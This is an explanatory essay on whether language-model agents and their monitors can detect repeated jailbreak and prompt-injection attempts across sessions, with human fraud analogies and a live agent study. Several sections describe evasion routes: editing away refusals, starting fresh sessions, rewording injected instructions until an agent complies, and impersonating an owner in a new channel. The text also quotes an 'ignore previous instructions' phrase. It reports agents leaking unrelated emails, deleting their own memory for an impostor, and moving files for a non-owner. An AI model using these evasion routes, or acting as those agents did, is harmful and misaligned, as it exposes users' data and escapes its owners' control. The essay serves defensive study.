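# Whether language-model agents can detect adversarial probing across repeated attempts

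## What a model can know about earlier attempts

Adversarial probing means sending a system repeated attempts, usually slightly varied, to find an input that makes it do something it should refuse. A common target is the language-model agent, a program in which a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, reads requests and acts on them with tools such as a customer database or an email account. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests and often put filters around them. But an attacker who is refused can easily try again, and the chance that at least one attempt gets through rises with the number of attempts. A defender would therefore like to know when an attempt is part of a series, which depends on how much of the earlier attempts the defender can still read.

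Suppose a man asks an online shop's customer-service agent for the home address of another customer, a woman he knows by name, and the agent refuses. He tries again as her brother with a birthday present to post, then as a courier with a torn label, then as a neighbour holding her parcel, until he has worded the request twenty ways. If he does this in one conversation, the model can see the nineteen earlier requests and refusals when the last request arrives, and the requests plainly come from one person. If he opens a new conversation each time, the model sees only the shop's instructions and a single message, such as the one about the torn label. An honest courier could have written the same message, so the model cannot tell that the man has asked before.

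Attackers probe mainly for vulnerability to jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions that an attacker plants in material the agent reads, such as a web page or a returns form, to make the agent act against its user or owner.

### The context window and the session

A model's context window is the text it can read when it produces its next output. It holds the operator's instructions, descriptions of the agent's tools, the messages so far and whatever the tools have returned. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, gives the upper limit for current models as a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* puts that at about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Twenty refused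 requests for an address take up almost none of the window, so there is usually room for them within one conversation, but the model may not attend to them. Anthropic warns that accuracy falls as the window fills, and a few refusals near the start of a long agent run could sit in the window without affecting what the model does next.

The model keeps nothing of the exchange outside its context window. OpenAI tells developers that each text request is independent and stateless. To continue a conversation, the application must resend the earlier messages or have OpenAI store and supply them. Anthropic describes its interface the same way and adds that the earlier replies in a history need not have come from Claude. Someone with direct access to such an interface therefore writes the history and can leave out the refusals. A visitor using the shop's chat window has less freedom because the shop's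 software assembles the history.

A session is one continuous conversation or agent run whose earlier content the model can still read. The definition requires this access because a conversation can continue after the model loses access to part of it.

### How the record disappears

The simplest way to remove an earlier attempt from the text a model reads is to edit the message. Many chat products let a user change an earlier message and continue from there, which leaves out the old wording and its refusal. Anthropic offers this option to users after a safety classifier, a filter that sorts text into allowed and disallowed, has blocked a message on one of its Opus models. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* requires an application that receives a classifier refusal to remove or rephrase the refused turn, or clear the whole history, because otherwise the refusals continue. The rule presumably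 exists so that honest users who trigger the filter by accident can continue, but it also removes the evidence of an attempt from the conversation.

Long conversations can also remove evidence of earlier attempts, though more gradually. Some chat applications discard the oldest text first when the window fills. Others use compaction, in which the application holds back the user's next message, asks the model to summarise the conversation so far, and then continues from the summary alone. Anthropic acknowledges that details may be lost. In the shop example, the summary might reduce nineteen refusals to a statement that the customer asked about a delivery address and the agent declined, which is accurate but doesn't show the number of attempts. Some older Claude models also lose the private reasoning they wrote in earlier turns, including any suspicions they recorded there. More recent ones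 keep that reasoning by default.

A model starts a new session with no record of earlier ones unless notes have been saved. Anthropic starts each session of Claude Code, its programming agent, with a fresh context window, then loads instruction files and notes that Claude has made about the user's corrections and preferences. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a more general system, in which the model saves files to a directory, the developer's application stores them, and the model checks the directory before it begins a later task. Such files can reveal probing only if the model thought an earlier attempt worth writing down and the later session opens the same directory, and neither is a safe assumption. If a developer gives each user a separate directory, which is sensible for privacy, someone who returns under a new name starts with an empty one. The notes also have other purposes. OpenAI's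 *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives names and dietary preferences as examples of what ChatGPT stores, and says that it does not remember every detail of past chats. A user can also avoid adding to the notes. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, a temporary chat creates no memories, and the user can set it to ignore existing ones.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries, short factual notes about earlier warning signs that a separate model writes and ChatGPT can consult in later conversations. Turning off the ordinary memory features does not disable the summaries. In internal tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations, safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and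 self-harm. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so the size of the gain is hard to judge, but the result is decent evidence that a note carried between sessions can change a model's behaviour. It bears only indirectly on probing, because the summaries so far cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and a person in distress has little reason to switch accounts to escape them. OpenAI says it may try similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

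### Refusing, recognising and reacting

If the shop's agent refuses all twenty requests, it has protected the address but may not have detected anything. People use "detection" to mean at least three different things, and a defence can do one without the others.

To refuse an attempt on its own merits, an agent needs only the attempt and a rule. It compares the courier's message with the shop's policy on customer data and declines, as it would if nobody had asked before. To recognise a pattern, the agent must establish that the courier, the brother and the neighbour are connected, which requires a record of all three. Reacting to the pattern means doing something the single message would not have justified, such as ending the conversation, calling in a member of staff, demanding proof of identity, or turning down a borderline question it would normally answer.

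A model can recognise repeated probing without acting on it. For example, it may remark that a customer has asked several times and then accept the customer's next story. A provider can also make probing harder without detecting it. Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before any output appears, which it says is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The charge applies in three areas, including biology, where the company's false alarms are rarest. It applies to a first blocked request as much as to a hundredth, so it makes probing more expensive without identifying who is probing.

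Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to close a conversation in its chat products, and the models do seem to both recognize repeated attempts and react to them when they use it. Anthropic built the feature mainly as a precaution in case models have welfare, and tells Claude to use it only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed. In tests before release, Opus 4 tended to end harmful conversations mainly when simulated users persisted after repeated refusals, so repetition changed its behavior. But the closure affects only that conversation. The user can immediately open another, or edit an earlier message in the closed one and continue from there.

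### Where a detector can sit

Detection can happen in the model itself, within the limits just described, or in a monitor, a separate program that reads the agent's traffic and flags misuse. The monitor is often a second language model. A monitor that reads one conversation at a time can compare all twenty wordings if they arrive in the same conversation. If the operator gives it the full transcript, it can also read refusals that were dropped from the agent's context window when earlier messages were summarized. When the wordings are spread across twenty separate conversations, it has no advantage over the agent. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, calls such detectors session-bound and argues that they cannot detect an attack in which every message looks like legitimate work.

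The provider, the company that runs the model, has the widest view because it can compare traffic from many accounts, but it needs stored records to do so. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for abuse monitoring for up to 30 days. Some business customers have had agreements under which it stores none of their content. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026), OpenAI said that its safety systems for those customers judged each interaction individually. It listed repeated probing of safeguards and coordination across accounts among the risks that a system may detect only by viewing interactions together. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable class of models for 30 days, with exceptions for some organisations. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies this change partly by citing an attacker who sends hundreds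 of slight variations of one prompt.

Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found such storage hard to accept, and both companies have since looked for a compromise. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing runs automated checks across related interactions without showing the content to OpenAI staff. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that can leave the records in the customer's own cloud storage, where automated checks read a rolling window of traffic and send any flags to the customer. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that this system reached public beta in November 2026. All these announcements are good evidence of what the providers' systems can read. They are weak evidence of how much those systems catch, because they include no detection rates and come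 from companies with a retention policy to defend or a product to introduce.

Even a provider with full records may struggle to link the man's twenty conversations, because all of the shop's customers reach the model through the shop's single account. Linking means establishing that several requests, sessions or accounts belong to the same actor or campaign. Unless the shop passes on an identifier for each visitor, the provider has to pick out the man's conversations from thousands of honest ones by what the messages have in common.

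### Stateless and stateful defences

Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, put the difference in a compact form. Let $x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_t$ be the requests in the order they arrive. A stateless classifier $C$ decides from the current request alone:

$$C(x_t) \in \{0, 1\}$$

where 1 means reject. A stateful classifier $C_s$ also uses a state $S_{t-1}$, its record of what came before, and then brings the record up to date with a rule $U$:

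$$C_s(x_t, S_{t-1}) \in \{0, 1\}, \qquad S_t = U(S_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The state $S_0$ at the start is empty.

In the shop example, the state is the number of times anyone has asked for this woman's address, $U$ adds one at each such request, and the classifier rejects requests once the count reaches five. The message about the torn label is plausible, so $C(x_{20}) = 0$ and the stateless classifier lets it through. The stateful classifier has counted nineteen earlier requests, so $C_s(x_{20}, 19) = 1$ and it rejects the message. If the software resets the count at the start of each conversation and the twenty requests arrive in separate conversations, the classifier computes $C_s(x_t, S_0)$ every time. Since $S_0$ never changes, the result depends on $x_t$ alone, as it would with a stateless classifier. A language model without saved notes is in the same position because its context window serves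 as the state. Compaction updates that state and discards information in the process, and a new session empties it.

The unit being judged can also differ. In the formulas above, $x_t$ is one request. If $x_t$ is instead a whole conversation, a monitor can read all of it and still be stateless between conversations. Sabolić and colleagues use "stateless" for defences that judge single requests, and say that most deployed defences are of this kind.

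Designers of stateful defences also disagree about whose history the state should hold. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) has the defender examine a buffer of one user's past requests and responses, linked by a stable account, and block that user once the accumulated evidence points to misuse. Other users aren't blocked, but an attacker may evade the defence by changing accounts. Sabolić and colleagues assume a defender with no account information, who must group requests by content across all traffic. The choice of the rule $U$ is equally unsettled, and a good rule can combine individually weak signs into strong evidence.

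### Recall and false alarms

Two measures of a detector's performance are recall, the share of real attacks it flags, and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests or conversations it flags. Suppose the shop's agent handles 10,000 conversations in a week, 50 of which are probing. A detector that flags 40 of the 50 has a recall of 80%. If it also flags 199 of the 9,950 harmless conversations, its false-positive rate is only 2%, but staff have 239 flagged conversations to read, and only about one in six is an attack. A stricter setting might lower the false-positive rate to 0.2%, or 20 conversations, and recall to 60%. Staff would then read 50 conversations, 30 of them attacks, and the detector would miss 20 attacks instead of 10.

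Both figures depend on whether one counts attempts or attackers. If a detector flags only the twelfth of the man's twenty attempts, its recall is 5% per attempt and 100% per attacker. If the ninth attempt already produced the address, the flag comes too late to protect anyone, though it may still help an investigation.

The choice of harmless traffic matters as much. Azarafrooz, whose test settings include a customer-support agent, reports false alarms separately for ordinary harmless traffic and for harmless traffic that resembles an attack. The shop gets plenty of such lookalikes. A customer may ask for her own address five times because the agent keeps misunderstanding her. Occasionally a real courier does have a torn label, and if his parcel is for the woman in the example, the counting rule rejects him too.

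## Human staff facing repeated manipulation

If the shop's customers telephoned instead of typing, a clerk who had just refused the brother might well recognise his voice when he rang back as a courier. People seem to have a defence here that language models lack. Schneier and Raghavan argue for a broader version of this view in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, an essay published in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2026, and compare language models with fast-food workers.

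### The drive-through worker

If a drive-through customer ordered a cheeseburger and fries, then told the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer, the worker would refuse. Language models fall for such tricks, according to Schneier and Raghavan, who attribute the difference to three layers of human defence. The first is instinct, partly inherited and partly cultural, which lets people judge tone, motive and risk from very little information and makes them careful about anything they cannot undo. The second is social learning, through which people remember who has helped or cheated them and treat them accordingly. The third is institutional. Employers train staff in procedures, approvals and escalation paths, so a worker who is unsure can ask a manager.

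People also have what Schneier and Raghavan call an "interruption reflex". When something feels off, they stop working on autopilot and think again. Schneier and Raghavan regard the lack of this reflex in language models as an engineering deficiency. They add that developers train models to give an answer and to please the user, so a model will decide for itself in cases where a worker would ask her boss.

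Most of these defenses involve judging a single request. A worker refuses to empty the cash drawer the first time anyone asks, and she would do so even if she remembered no earlier customers. The interruption reflex can also work on a first request, although a third strange call in one afternoon might trigger it too. Procedures usually apply to one transaction at a time, unless they require staff to record what they refused. Only social learning inherently depends on repetition, because staff must have met a cheat before they can remember him. It also helps least at a drive-through window, where most customers are strangers.

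Schneier and Raghavan write that models "do not learn human defenses from repeated interactions". This is true of a deployed model in the sense that talking to it does not retrain it. The broader claim needs qualifying, because a model can read earlier refusals in the same session, and saved notes can carry a warning into the next one. In one live laboratory, agents with memory warned each other about a requester. Schneier and Raghavan also say that vendors can block a particular technique once it is discovered, though they expect the supply of new techniques to be endless. Such fixes reach the model through its developer and address the technique, not the person who used it.

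Repetition can also favour the attacker, as the essay acknowledges. Many successful frauds are slow. In the "big store" cons of the 1930s, teams of swindlers built fake businesses to draw victims in. In modern "pig-butchering" frauds, a scammer gains someone's trust over a long series of online exchanges before taking the money. The scammer seems trustworthy because the victim remembers those exchanges.

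Schneier and Raghavan conclude that current models are far more gullible than people. They support this with examples, such as a story about a Taco Bell ordering system that crashed when a customer asked for 18,000 cups of water, but they don't measure gullibility in models or people. For people, at least, court records and one good experiment provide evidence.

### One caller and many restaurants

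The essay mentions a man who telephoned fast-food restaurants in the 1990s and 2000s, said he was a police officer, and talked managers into strip-searching employees. Acree (2009) describes the calls in detail in *McDonald's Corporation v. Louise Ogborn*, an opinion for the Kentucky Court of Appeals. Between 1994 and 2004 the caller, whom no court ever identified, succeeded more than thirty times at McDonald's restaurants alone.

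The lawsuit arose from a call to a restaurant in Mount Washington, Kentucky, in April 2004. The caller told an assistant manager that he was investigating a theft, and on his instructions she searched an eighteen-year-old employee and took away her clothes. He then asked for a male employee to guard the employee who had been searched. A cook came, spoke to the caller for several minutes, told the manager in strong language that the situation was unacceptable, and went back to work. The caller asked for someone else. The manager sent for her fiancé, who obeyed the caller for nearly two hours and sexually assaulted the employee. After the fiancé left, a maintenance worker took the phone, and he and several colleagues concluded that the call, which had gone on for more than three hours, was a fraud.

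The interruption reflex worked in two of these people. QSRweb's *McDonald's opens defense in strip-search trial* (2007) reported that the cook and the maintenance worker told the jury that common sense had shown them the demands were wrong. But the cook refused only his own part and did nothing about the rest. The manager knew that he had refused, and the young woman objected the whole time, so the manager had ample warning to remember, but she carried on. The expert witnesses attributed this to a strong human instinct to obey perceived authority, which complicates the argument that instinct is a defence.

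At each new restaurant, the caller reached a manager who had never heard his story. McDonald's could have warned its managers, because its legal department had documented the hoaxes. Acree held that the evidence supported finding that management had consciously decided not to train or warn restaurant staff, and that a proper warning would have stopped the hoax from succeeding again. In ABC News' *McDonald's Response* (2005), the company said it had given managers guidance about hoax calls several times before the incident, and it quoted a passage from its operations manual that forbids searches and tells staff to call the local police. If that guidance reached Mount Washington, it did not stop the manager there. McDonald's issued the statement while the lawsuit was pending and gave no date for the passage. A jury later heard both sides over four weeks and found against the company, so the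 court's version deserves more weight.

Outsiders had less trouble linking the calls. According to The Vindicator's *Hoax involving strip-search calls crosses country*, investigators believed that one man had made dozens of these calls across the United States since 1999. The Mount Washington police found the earlier cases with an internet keyword search.

Nobody seems to have counted the managers who hung up on the caller, so his thirty successes could mean that he fooled one manager in two or one in fifty. Overlawyered's *Posts Tagged ‘failure to warn’*, a legal commentary, says he rang dozens of restaurants until he found someone who believed him, but it identifies the caller as a man whom a jury had acquitted. A low success rate would not have stopped him, because a refusal at one restaurant did not make the next call harder.

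### Fifty calls to mobile carriers

*An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* (Lee, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020) counted the refusals. In a SIM swap, someone poses as a mobile customer and persuades the carrier to move the customer's number to a new SIM card, the chip that ties a number to a phone. The impostor then receives the customer's calls and text messages, including login codes.

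The researchers, all at Princeton University, created ten identities and used them to open 50 prepaid accounts, ten with each of five American carriers. They made calls and sent messages from each account for at least a week to give it a history. Between May and July 2019, research assistants called customer service about each account, said the SIM card seemed faulty, and asked to move the number to a new card they had. The assistants followed a script and played a deliberately weak attacker who started with only the customer's name and phone number. They did not flatter or threaten anyone, or fake the number they were calling from. When they could not answer a security challenge, they claimed to have forgotten the answer or gave a wrong one, and waited for the next challenge.

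| Carrier | Calls | Swaps granted | After one passed challenge | With no challenge passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| T-Mobile | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Verizon | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Tracfone | 10 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| US Mobile | 10 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 50 | 39 | 30 | 9 |

The assistants got the number moved in 39 of 50 calls. They never needed to pass more than one challenge, and earlier failures did not count against them. At T-Mobile, representatives made the same three checks in the same order on all ten calls. The assistants could pass only the last check, so every representative who approved a swap there had just heard them fail the first two. One AT&T representative let the caller guess repeatedly at a date and indicated whether the guesses were getting closer. At Tracfone and US Mobile, the assistants could not pass any challenge, but they succeeded when representatives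 moved the number without authenticating them, which the carriers' software allowed.

These representatives could easily remember two wrong answers for the length of a phone call, but they seem to have lacked a rule that gave those answers any weight, since one correct answer was enough however many wrong ones came before it. In the notation for stateful defences, the state $S_{t-1}$ contained the failures, but the classifier did not use them. The policy is understandable because honest customers forget their PINs too, and a carrier that treats two failed answers as an attack will turn some of them away. Lee and colleagues judged that the carriers had put too much emphasis on ease of use, but they did not measure how often honest customers fail.

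They recommended that carriers respond to failed attempts, for instance by delaying the swap for 24 hours and notifying the customer, or by refusing the caller's requests for a period. To keep refusing after the call ends, a carrier needs a record that lasts as long as the refusal and that every other representative can see.

Because the assistants asked for one swap per account, the study shows what persistence achieves within a call and leaves open what happens when a refused caller rings back. Its figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose each call succeeds with probability $p$, whatever happened on earlier calls. The chance of at least one success in $n$ calls is then

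$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

US Mobile, the strictest carrier in the study, granted three requests in ten, so $p$ is about 0.3. A caller would have about a 66% chance of succeeding within three calls and about an 83% chance within five. Ten calls are too few to estimate $p$ precisely, and these figures assume that calls are independent, which may be wrong. If the first representative leaves a note on the account and the second reads it, the second call should be less likely to succeed. Without the note, even US Mobile seems vulnerable to a caller who can spend a few hours trying.

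The success rates come from tests of prepaid accounts in 2019. The researchers also tried one ordinary contract account at each of the three largest carriers and found tentative signs of stronger checks. T-Mobile told them in January 2020 that it had stopped using one of the weak checks. In November 2023 the US telecommunications regulator adopted stricter authentication rules, which Lee and colleagues say cite their research more than 50 times. Schneier already knew the study when he wrote about drive-through workers. He had written in *SIM Hijacking* that the carriers' added security measures weren't helping.

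### Ringing back, and wearing people down

Criminals who target company help desks call more than once. *Scattered Spider*, a 2023 advisory by the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA that they and several allied agencies updated in July 2025, describes a group whose members pose as employees and often spread the deception over several calls. They use the early calls to collect information and the last to ask the help desk to reset a password. The pattern resembles a decomposition attack, in which someone splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign by SCATTERED SPIDER*, the callers in almost all the 2025 incidents observed answered the verification questions correctly. The employee who takes the last call therefore has little reason to refuse the request, unless a colleague has mentioned the odd questions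 in earlier calls. These publications are good evidence that attackers build on earlier calls, but weaker evidence that they call the same desk until a more obliging employee answers, because neither gives the number of calls that help desks turned away.

The 2020 break-in at Twitter comes closer to that pattern. According to ArentFox Schiff's *NYDFS Issues Report on Twitter Hack*, a law firm's summary of the investigation by New York's financial regulator, the attackers began calling employees on the afternoon of 14 July, claiming to be from Twitter's IT help desk. TechTarget's account of the same investigation says that some employees reported the calls to the internal fraud team, while at least one believed the callers. CPO Magazine reports that Twitter first learned of the attack from the suspicious employees on 15 July and had cut off the stolen access by 8:41 that evening. By then the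 attackers had taken over accounts belonging to public figures and cryptocurrency firms. The employees' reports probably shortened the attack but could not prevent it, because the attackers needed only one person to believe them before the warning spread.

Some attackers openly target the same person again and again. Many companies protect logins with a prompt that the employee must accept on her phone. An FBI and CISA advisory lists repeated prompts among Scattered Spider's methods and says that they lead employees to press "Accept". Security specialists call this MFA fatigue, after multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity. The employee can see the whole series of attempts without anyone linking them for her, and she presumably finds the prompts strange. But she has to refuse every one, and accepting a single prompt makes the interruptions stop. A limit on the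 number of prompts would therefore protect her better than her memory of the earlier ones does. The advisory gives no figure for how many people give in.

### Who remembers the caller

Schneier and Raghavan are probably right that people would refuse the absurd request at the window, but a worker needs no memory to do so. The human record supports a narrower claim about repetition. A clerk who deals with the same man twice may recognise his voice or his story without a system designed for it, while a model in a new session cannot. That advantage is plausible, but none of these cases measures it, because the Princeton assistants made one request per account and the restaurant caller kept moving on to people who had never spoken to him.

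A large call centre has much the same problem as a model that starts every session afresh. Someone who calls back will probably reach a different employee, who will know about the first call only if a colleague recorded it and the employee reads the note. The employee also needs instructions for how to respond. McDonald's had such notes but, according to the court, kept them from the people answering the phone. Sharing notes more widely is also risky, because attackers may read them. The FBI and CISA report that Scattered Spider's members search a victim company's internal messages for signs that staff have noticed them, and frequently join the conference calls in which the company plans its response.

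Schneier and Raghavan's advice for a drive-through agent would help detect repeated attempts, although they give it for a different reason. They would train the agent narrowly on food orders and have it pass everything else to a manager. A manager who receives every odd request can notice that five of them are similar, even if each reached the agent in a separate session. Detection then depends heavily on the manager's judgment. In Mount Washington, the manager believed the caller, while a cook and a maintenance worker did not.

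## Agents with memory in a live laboratory

Some language-model agents can leave notes for their own later sessions, including about requests they have refused. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six such agents for two weeks while other researchers tried to trick them. In several episodes, a researcher came back after being refused, and the agents' messages show how they interpreted this.

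### Six agents and twenty researchers

The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging apps, tools, a scheduler and a set of files. Each had an email account and its own virtual machine, which ran day and night. They talked to people and to each other mainly on Discord, a chat service divided into servers and channels. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Doug and Mira used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and shared a second Discord server. All six could run any shell command on their machines and rewrite any of their own files, including their operating instructions.

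Every agent had an owner who set it up and controlled it. Chris owned Ash, and Andy owned Doug and Mira. Twenty AI researchers took part, most of them as outsiders with no authority over the agents. The organisers encouraged them to probe and try to break the agents. The paper describes eleven main cases, most of them failures, and five more in which an attack did not work as planned.

This arrangement goes against OpenClaw's security guidance, which treats an agent as one person's assistant and warns against letting untrusted people into the agent's channels. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this in the later web version of the study. The results are therefore a poor guide to how OpenClaw behaves when used as its developers intend. They are more relevant to an agent that any stranger can address, such as the shop's customer-service agent.

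The paper uses words like "believed" and "refused" as shorthand for what an agent visibly did. "Recognised a pattern" has to be read the same way here, to mean that the agent wrote a message connecting one attempt with another.

### How the memory files work

*OpenClaw AI Agents*, an introduction by Bau Lab, the Northeastern University group behind much of the study, contrasts these agents with a chatbot that keeps no memory of its user after the tab closes. The model inside an OpenClaw agent also retains nothing between sessions. When a message arrives, OpenClaw assembles a prompt from the chat history, the agent's skills and its permitted tools, and then calls the model (*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, 2026). Information from another session can affect the reply only if a file brings it into that prompt, and different files are added in different ways.

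| File | What it holds | When the model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and profile files | Operating rules, persona, notes on tools and on the user | Every turn |
| MEMORY.md | Long-term facts, preferences and decisions | Private sessions only, never group chats |
| Daily logs | Running notes on events | When the agent obeys an instruction to open the logs for today and yesterday |
| Any memory file | Passages that match a query | When the agent runs a search |

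OpenClaw also prompts the agent to save important information shortly before compaction.

Suppose Ash refuses a stranger in a group channel and should take that refusal into account the next time. A note in MEMORY.md won't reach another group session. A note in the daily log helps if the agent opens the log, but after two days the agent would have to search for it. A line in the operating instructions would reach every session, but the agent would have to change its own rules because of one odd request.

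Bau Lab's *Memory Dashboard* (2026) counts 335 sessions by the agents Ash, Doug and Mira over 22 days, with 707 edits to text files and 71 writes to MEMORY.md. On average, the agents wrote to long-term memory about once every five sessions, on any subject. Shapira and colleagues found that memory from one session to the next was "fairly unreliable" in practice.

One exchange in the appendix shows how this affected a returning requester. Shortly after midnight on 6 February, a researcher called Aditya complained to Ash in a group channel that it kept replying that Aditya's emails had arrived empty. Eight hours later, Aditya opened a private channel and asked whether Ash remembered the conversation. Ash replied, "I wake up fresh each session", and said it kept only what was in its memory files. Aditya pasted in a transcript, and Ash apologised for the mistakes it found there and carried on.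 Ash had found no record of its own to check the transcript against, so it relied on Aditya for its knowledge of Aditya's past behaviour. Before the conversation ended, Ash sent Aditya a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to Aditya.

### Fourteen refusals in a row

The longest run of refusals in the study is case 12, in which a researcher called Sam tried to make an unnamed agent pass harmful instructions to other agents. Sam first put the instructions in encoded text, then in a picture. Later Sam claimed to have switched off the safety settings and asked how to hotwire a car. Finally, Sam combined fake marks of authority with role-play. The agent refused every time. Shapira and colleagues count "over 14 variations", although it is unclear whether this covers all of Sam's attempts or only the last kind.

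The agent could evidently read the earlier attempts, because it described the picture as a variant of the previous text attack. The two looked little alike, so the agent had connected them by their purpose. This connection probably did not affect the outcome, because the picture contained a request the agent would have refused from anyone, and Shapira and colleagues attribute the refusals to the content of the requests. They report no further reaction, such as a message to the owner, so Sam could keep trying without penalty.

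Fourteen refusals are also weaker evidence than they look. If each variation independently had a one-in-ten chance of succeeding, an agent would still refuse all fourteen about 23% of the time.

Two other agents also held to their refusals. Ash declined to forge the sender of an email for Natalie Shapira, the study's lead author, and kept declining when she called the request an experiment and then a harmless exercise. Jarvis had already shown Aditya the contents of stored emails, but it refused to alter them despite his several arguments. These cases show that an agent can repeat a refusal within one conversation, but they give no evidence that repeated requests made either agent warier.

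One hint that distrust outlasted the request that caused it is a screenshot in the appendix. It shows an agent that had come to distrust a user answering that user's harmless request with a burst of messages. If distrust caused the burst, it changed the agent's behaviour even when there was no probing to detect.

### Pressure from someone with a real complaint

Ash did much worse in case 7, though it had the whole conversation in its context window. It had published a post that named six researchers without their consent. One of them, Alex, objected in a public channel, then rejected each remedy Ash offered and demanded more. Ash offered to remove his name. It then deleted all the researchers' names from its memory files, showed him a record of the deletions, and agreed to leave the server. It wrote "I'm done responding" over a dozen times but replied again whenever someone new addressed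 it.

Ash did judge some of the demands on their merits. It refused to delete all of MEMORY.md, and kept refusing when Alex made forgiveness conditional on the deletion. But according to Shapira and colleagues, it failed to consider whether the escalating demands might be malicious. They suggest that training to be helpful and to respond to distress made Ash easy to exploit. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

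Recognizing the probing might not have protected Ash, because it had no way to mute the channel. Anthropic's feature for closing a conversation would have given it one. Ash had failed for over an hour to stop the exchange when its owner, Chris, ended it with one message, telling Ash that the server belonged to it and that it should remove anyone who wanted it gone. Ash immediately agreed to stay.

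The case shows a problem with treating persistence as a sign of attack. Alex was testing the agent, but the breach of privacy was real, and an ordinary user might also have rejected the first apology. A detector that counted complaints would have flagged Alex correctly, but it would presumably also flag a user with an honest complaint.

### The same account in a new channel

In case 8, a researcher repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash called the requests suspicious, refused to deal with the researcher further and referred such matters to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account's Discord user ID, which stays the same when the display name changes, was not its owner's, and refused.

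Up to this point Ash had worked well as a detector. It had recognised a series of requests, reacted to the person as well as to the individual message, and linked a new name to an old account. The researcher then opened a private channel under the same false name, where Ash could not read the earlier conversation or its own conclusion that the requester was suspicious. Ash accepted the name and carried out privileged requests, including deleting its own memory files.

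Linking attempts is hard when an attacker uses many accounts, but this researcher used only one. The user ID was presumably as available in the new channel as in the old one. Ash had shown that it could use the ID, but it had no reason to check it. A note in MEMORY.md might have given it a reason, if OpenClaw treated the new channel as a private session, but Shapira and colleagues mention no such note.

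They suggest putting the owner's user ID into the agent's permanent instructions. That would have stopped this impersonation, since Ash could have checked the ID in any channel. But it would only give Ash grounds to refuse a single message, and Ash would still not know that it had met the requester before. The same person could return under another name with a request that doesn't depend on being Chris. The software around the model could store each refusal under the requester's user ID and show the list to the agent whenever that account writes, in any channel. This simple stateful defence would work until the requester opened a second account.

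Several researchers tried to impersonate Ash's owner and failed before one succeeded. As with the man who telephoned restaurants, the earlier refusals did not make later attempts any harder.

In case 10, Ash's refusals helped the attacker. A researcher, Negev, got Ash to save a link to an outside document and then put instructions in the document, a form of prompt injection. Shapira and colleagues report in the web version that Ash refused about half the time. After a refusal, Negev reworded the instructions, sometimes using the reasons Ash had given, and Ash eventually complied in every case. Even without better wording, an agent that refuses half the time and judges each attempt independently has about a 94% chance of complying within four attempts. Ash's refusals were reasonable as single decisions, but it didn't treat a reworded instruction as more suspicious after refusing the previous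 version.

### Doug warns Mira

The study's best example of recognition depended on two agents sharing information about their work. On 3 February, Natalie separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file (case 16). Doug refused and Mira complied. Andy later sent a routine reminder to check email, and both agents posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. After reading Mira's summary, Doug warned her that Natalie was "running the same pattern on both of us". The warning described the steps: a genuine conversation about research, then a request to list the contents of a directory, then a request to move files.

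Doug was right about what was happening. Natalie was testing what the agents would do for someone who was not their owner, and the agents had already complied with most of her other requests. Each step looked minor, much as in a decomposition attack, and Mira had considered each one separately. After the warning, Mira asked Andy for guidance. It then admitted that it had grown comfortable with "just this small thing" and missed the pattern, and it promised to refuse such requests from Natalie in future.

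Doug had as evidence its own exchange with Natalie and Mira's summary of a parallel one. Mira had seen most of the sequence in its own dealings with Natalie but saw the connection only after Doug pointed it out. Both agents used the same model, so a better model doesn't explain why one refused and the other complied. Mira attributed the difference to having put more trust in the research setting. An agent's account of its reasons isn't strong evidence, but the difference suggests that agents sharing a model can still catch each other's mistakes.

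The warning came after Mira had moved the file, so it could only protect against a later request, and it is unknown whether it would have done so. The original paper stated that the agents had updated their behaviour. The web version is more cautious because Shapira and colleagues found no lasting entry for the new policy in Mira's memory files. If Natalie had returned in a fresh session, Mira might well have moved the next file. The only recorded effect of the warning was a change in what Mira wrote in one channel. The exchange also depended on Andy's reminder, which happened to put the two summaries in the same place.

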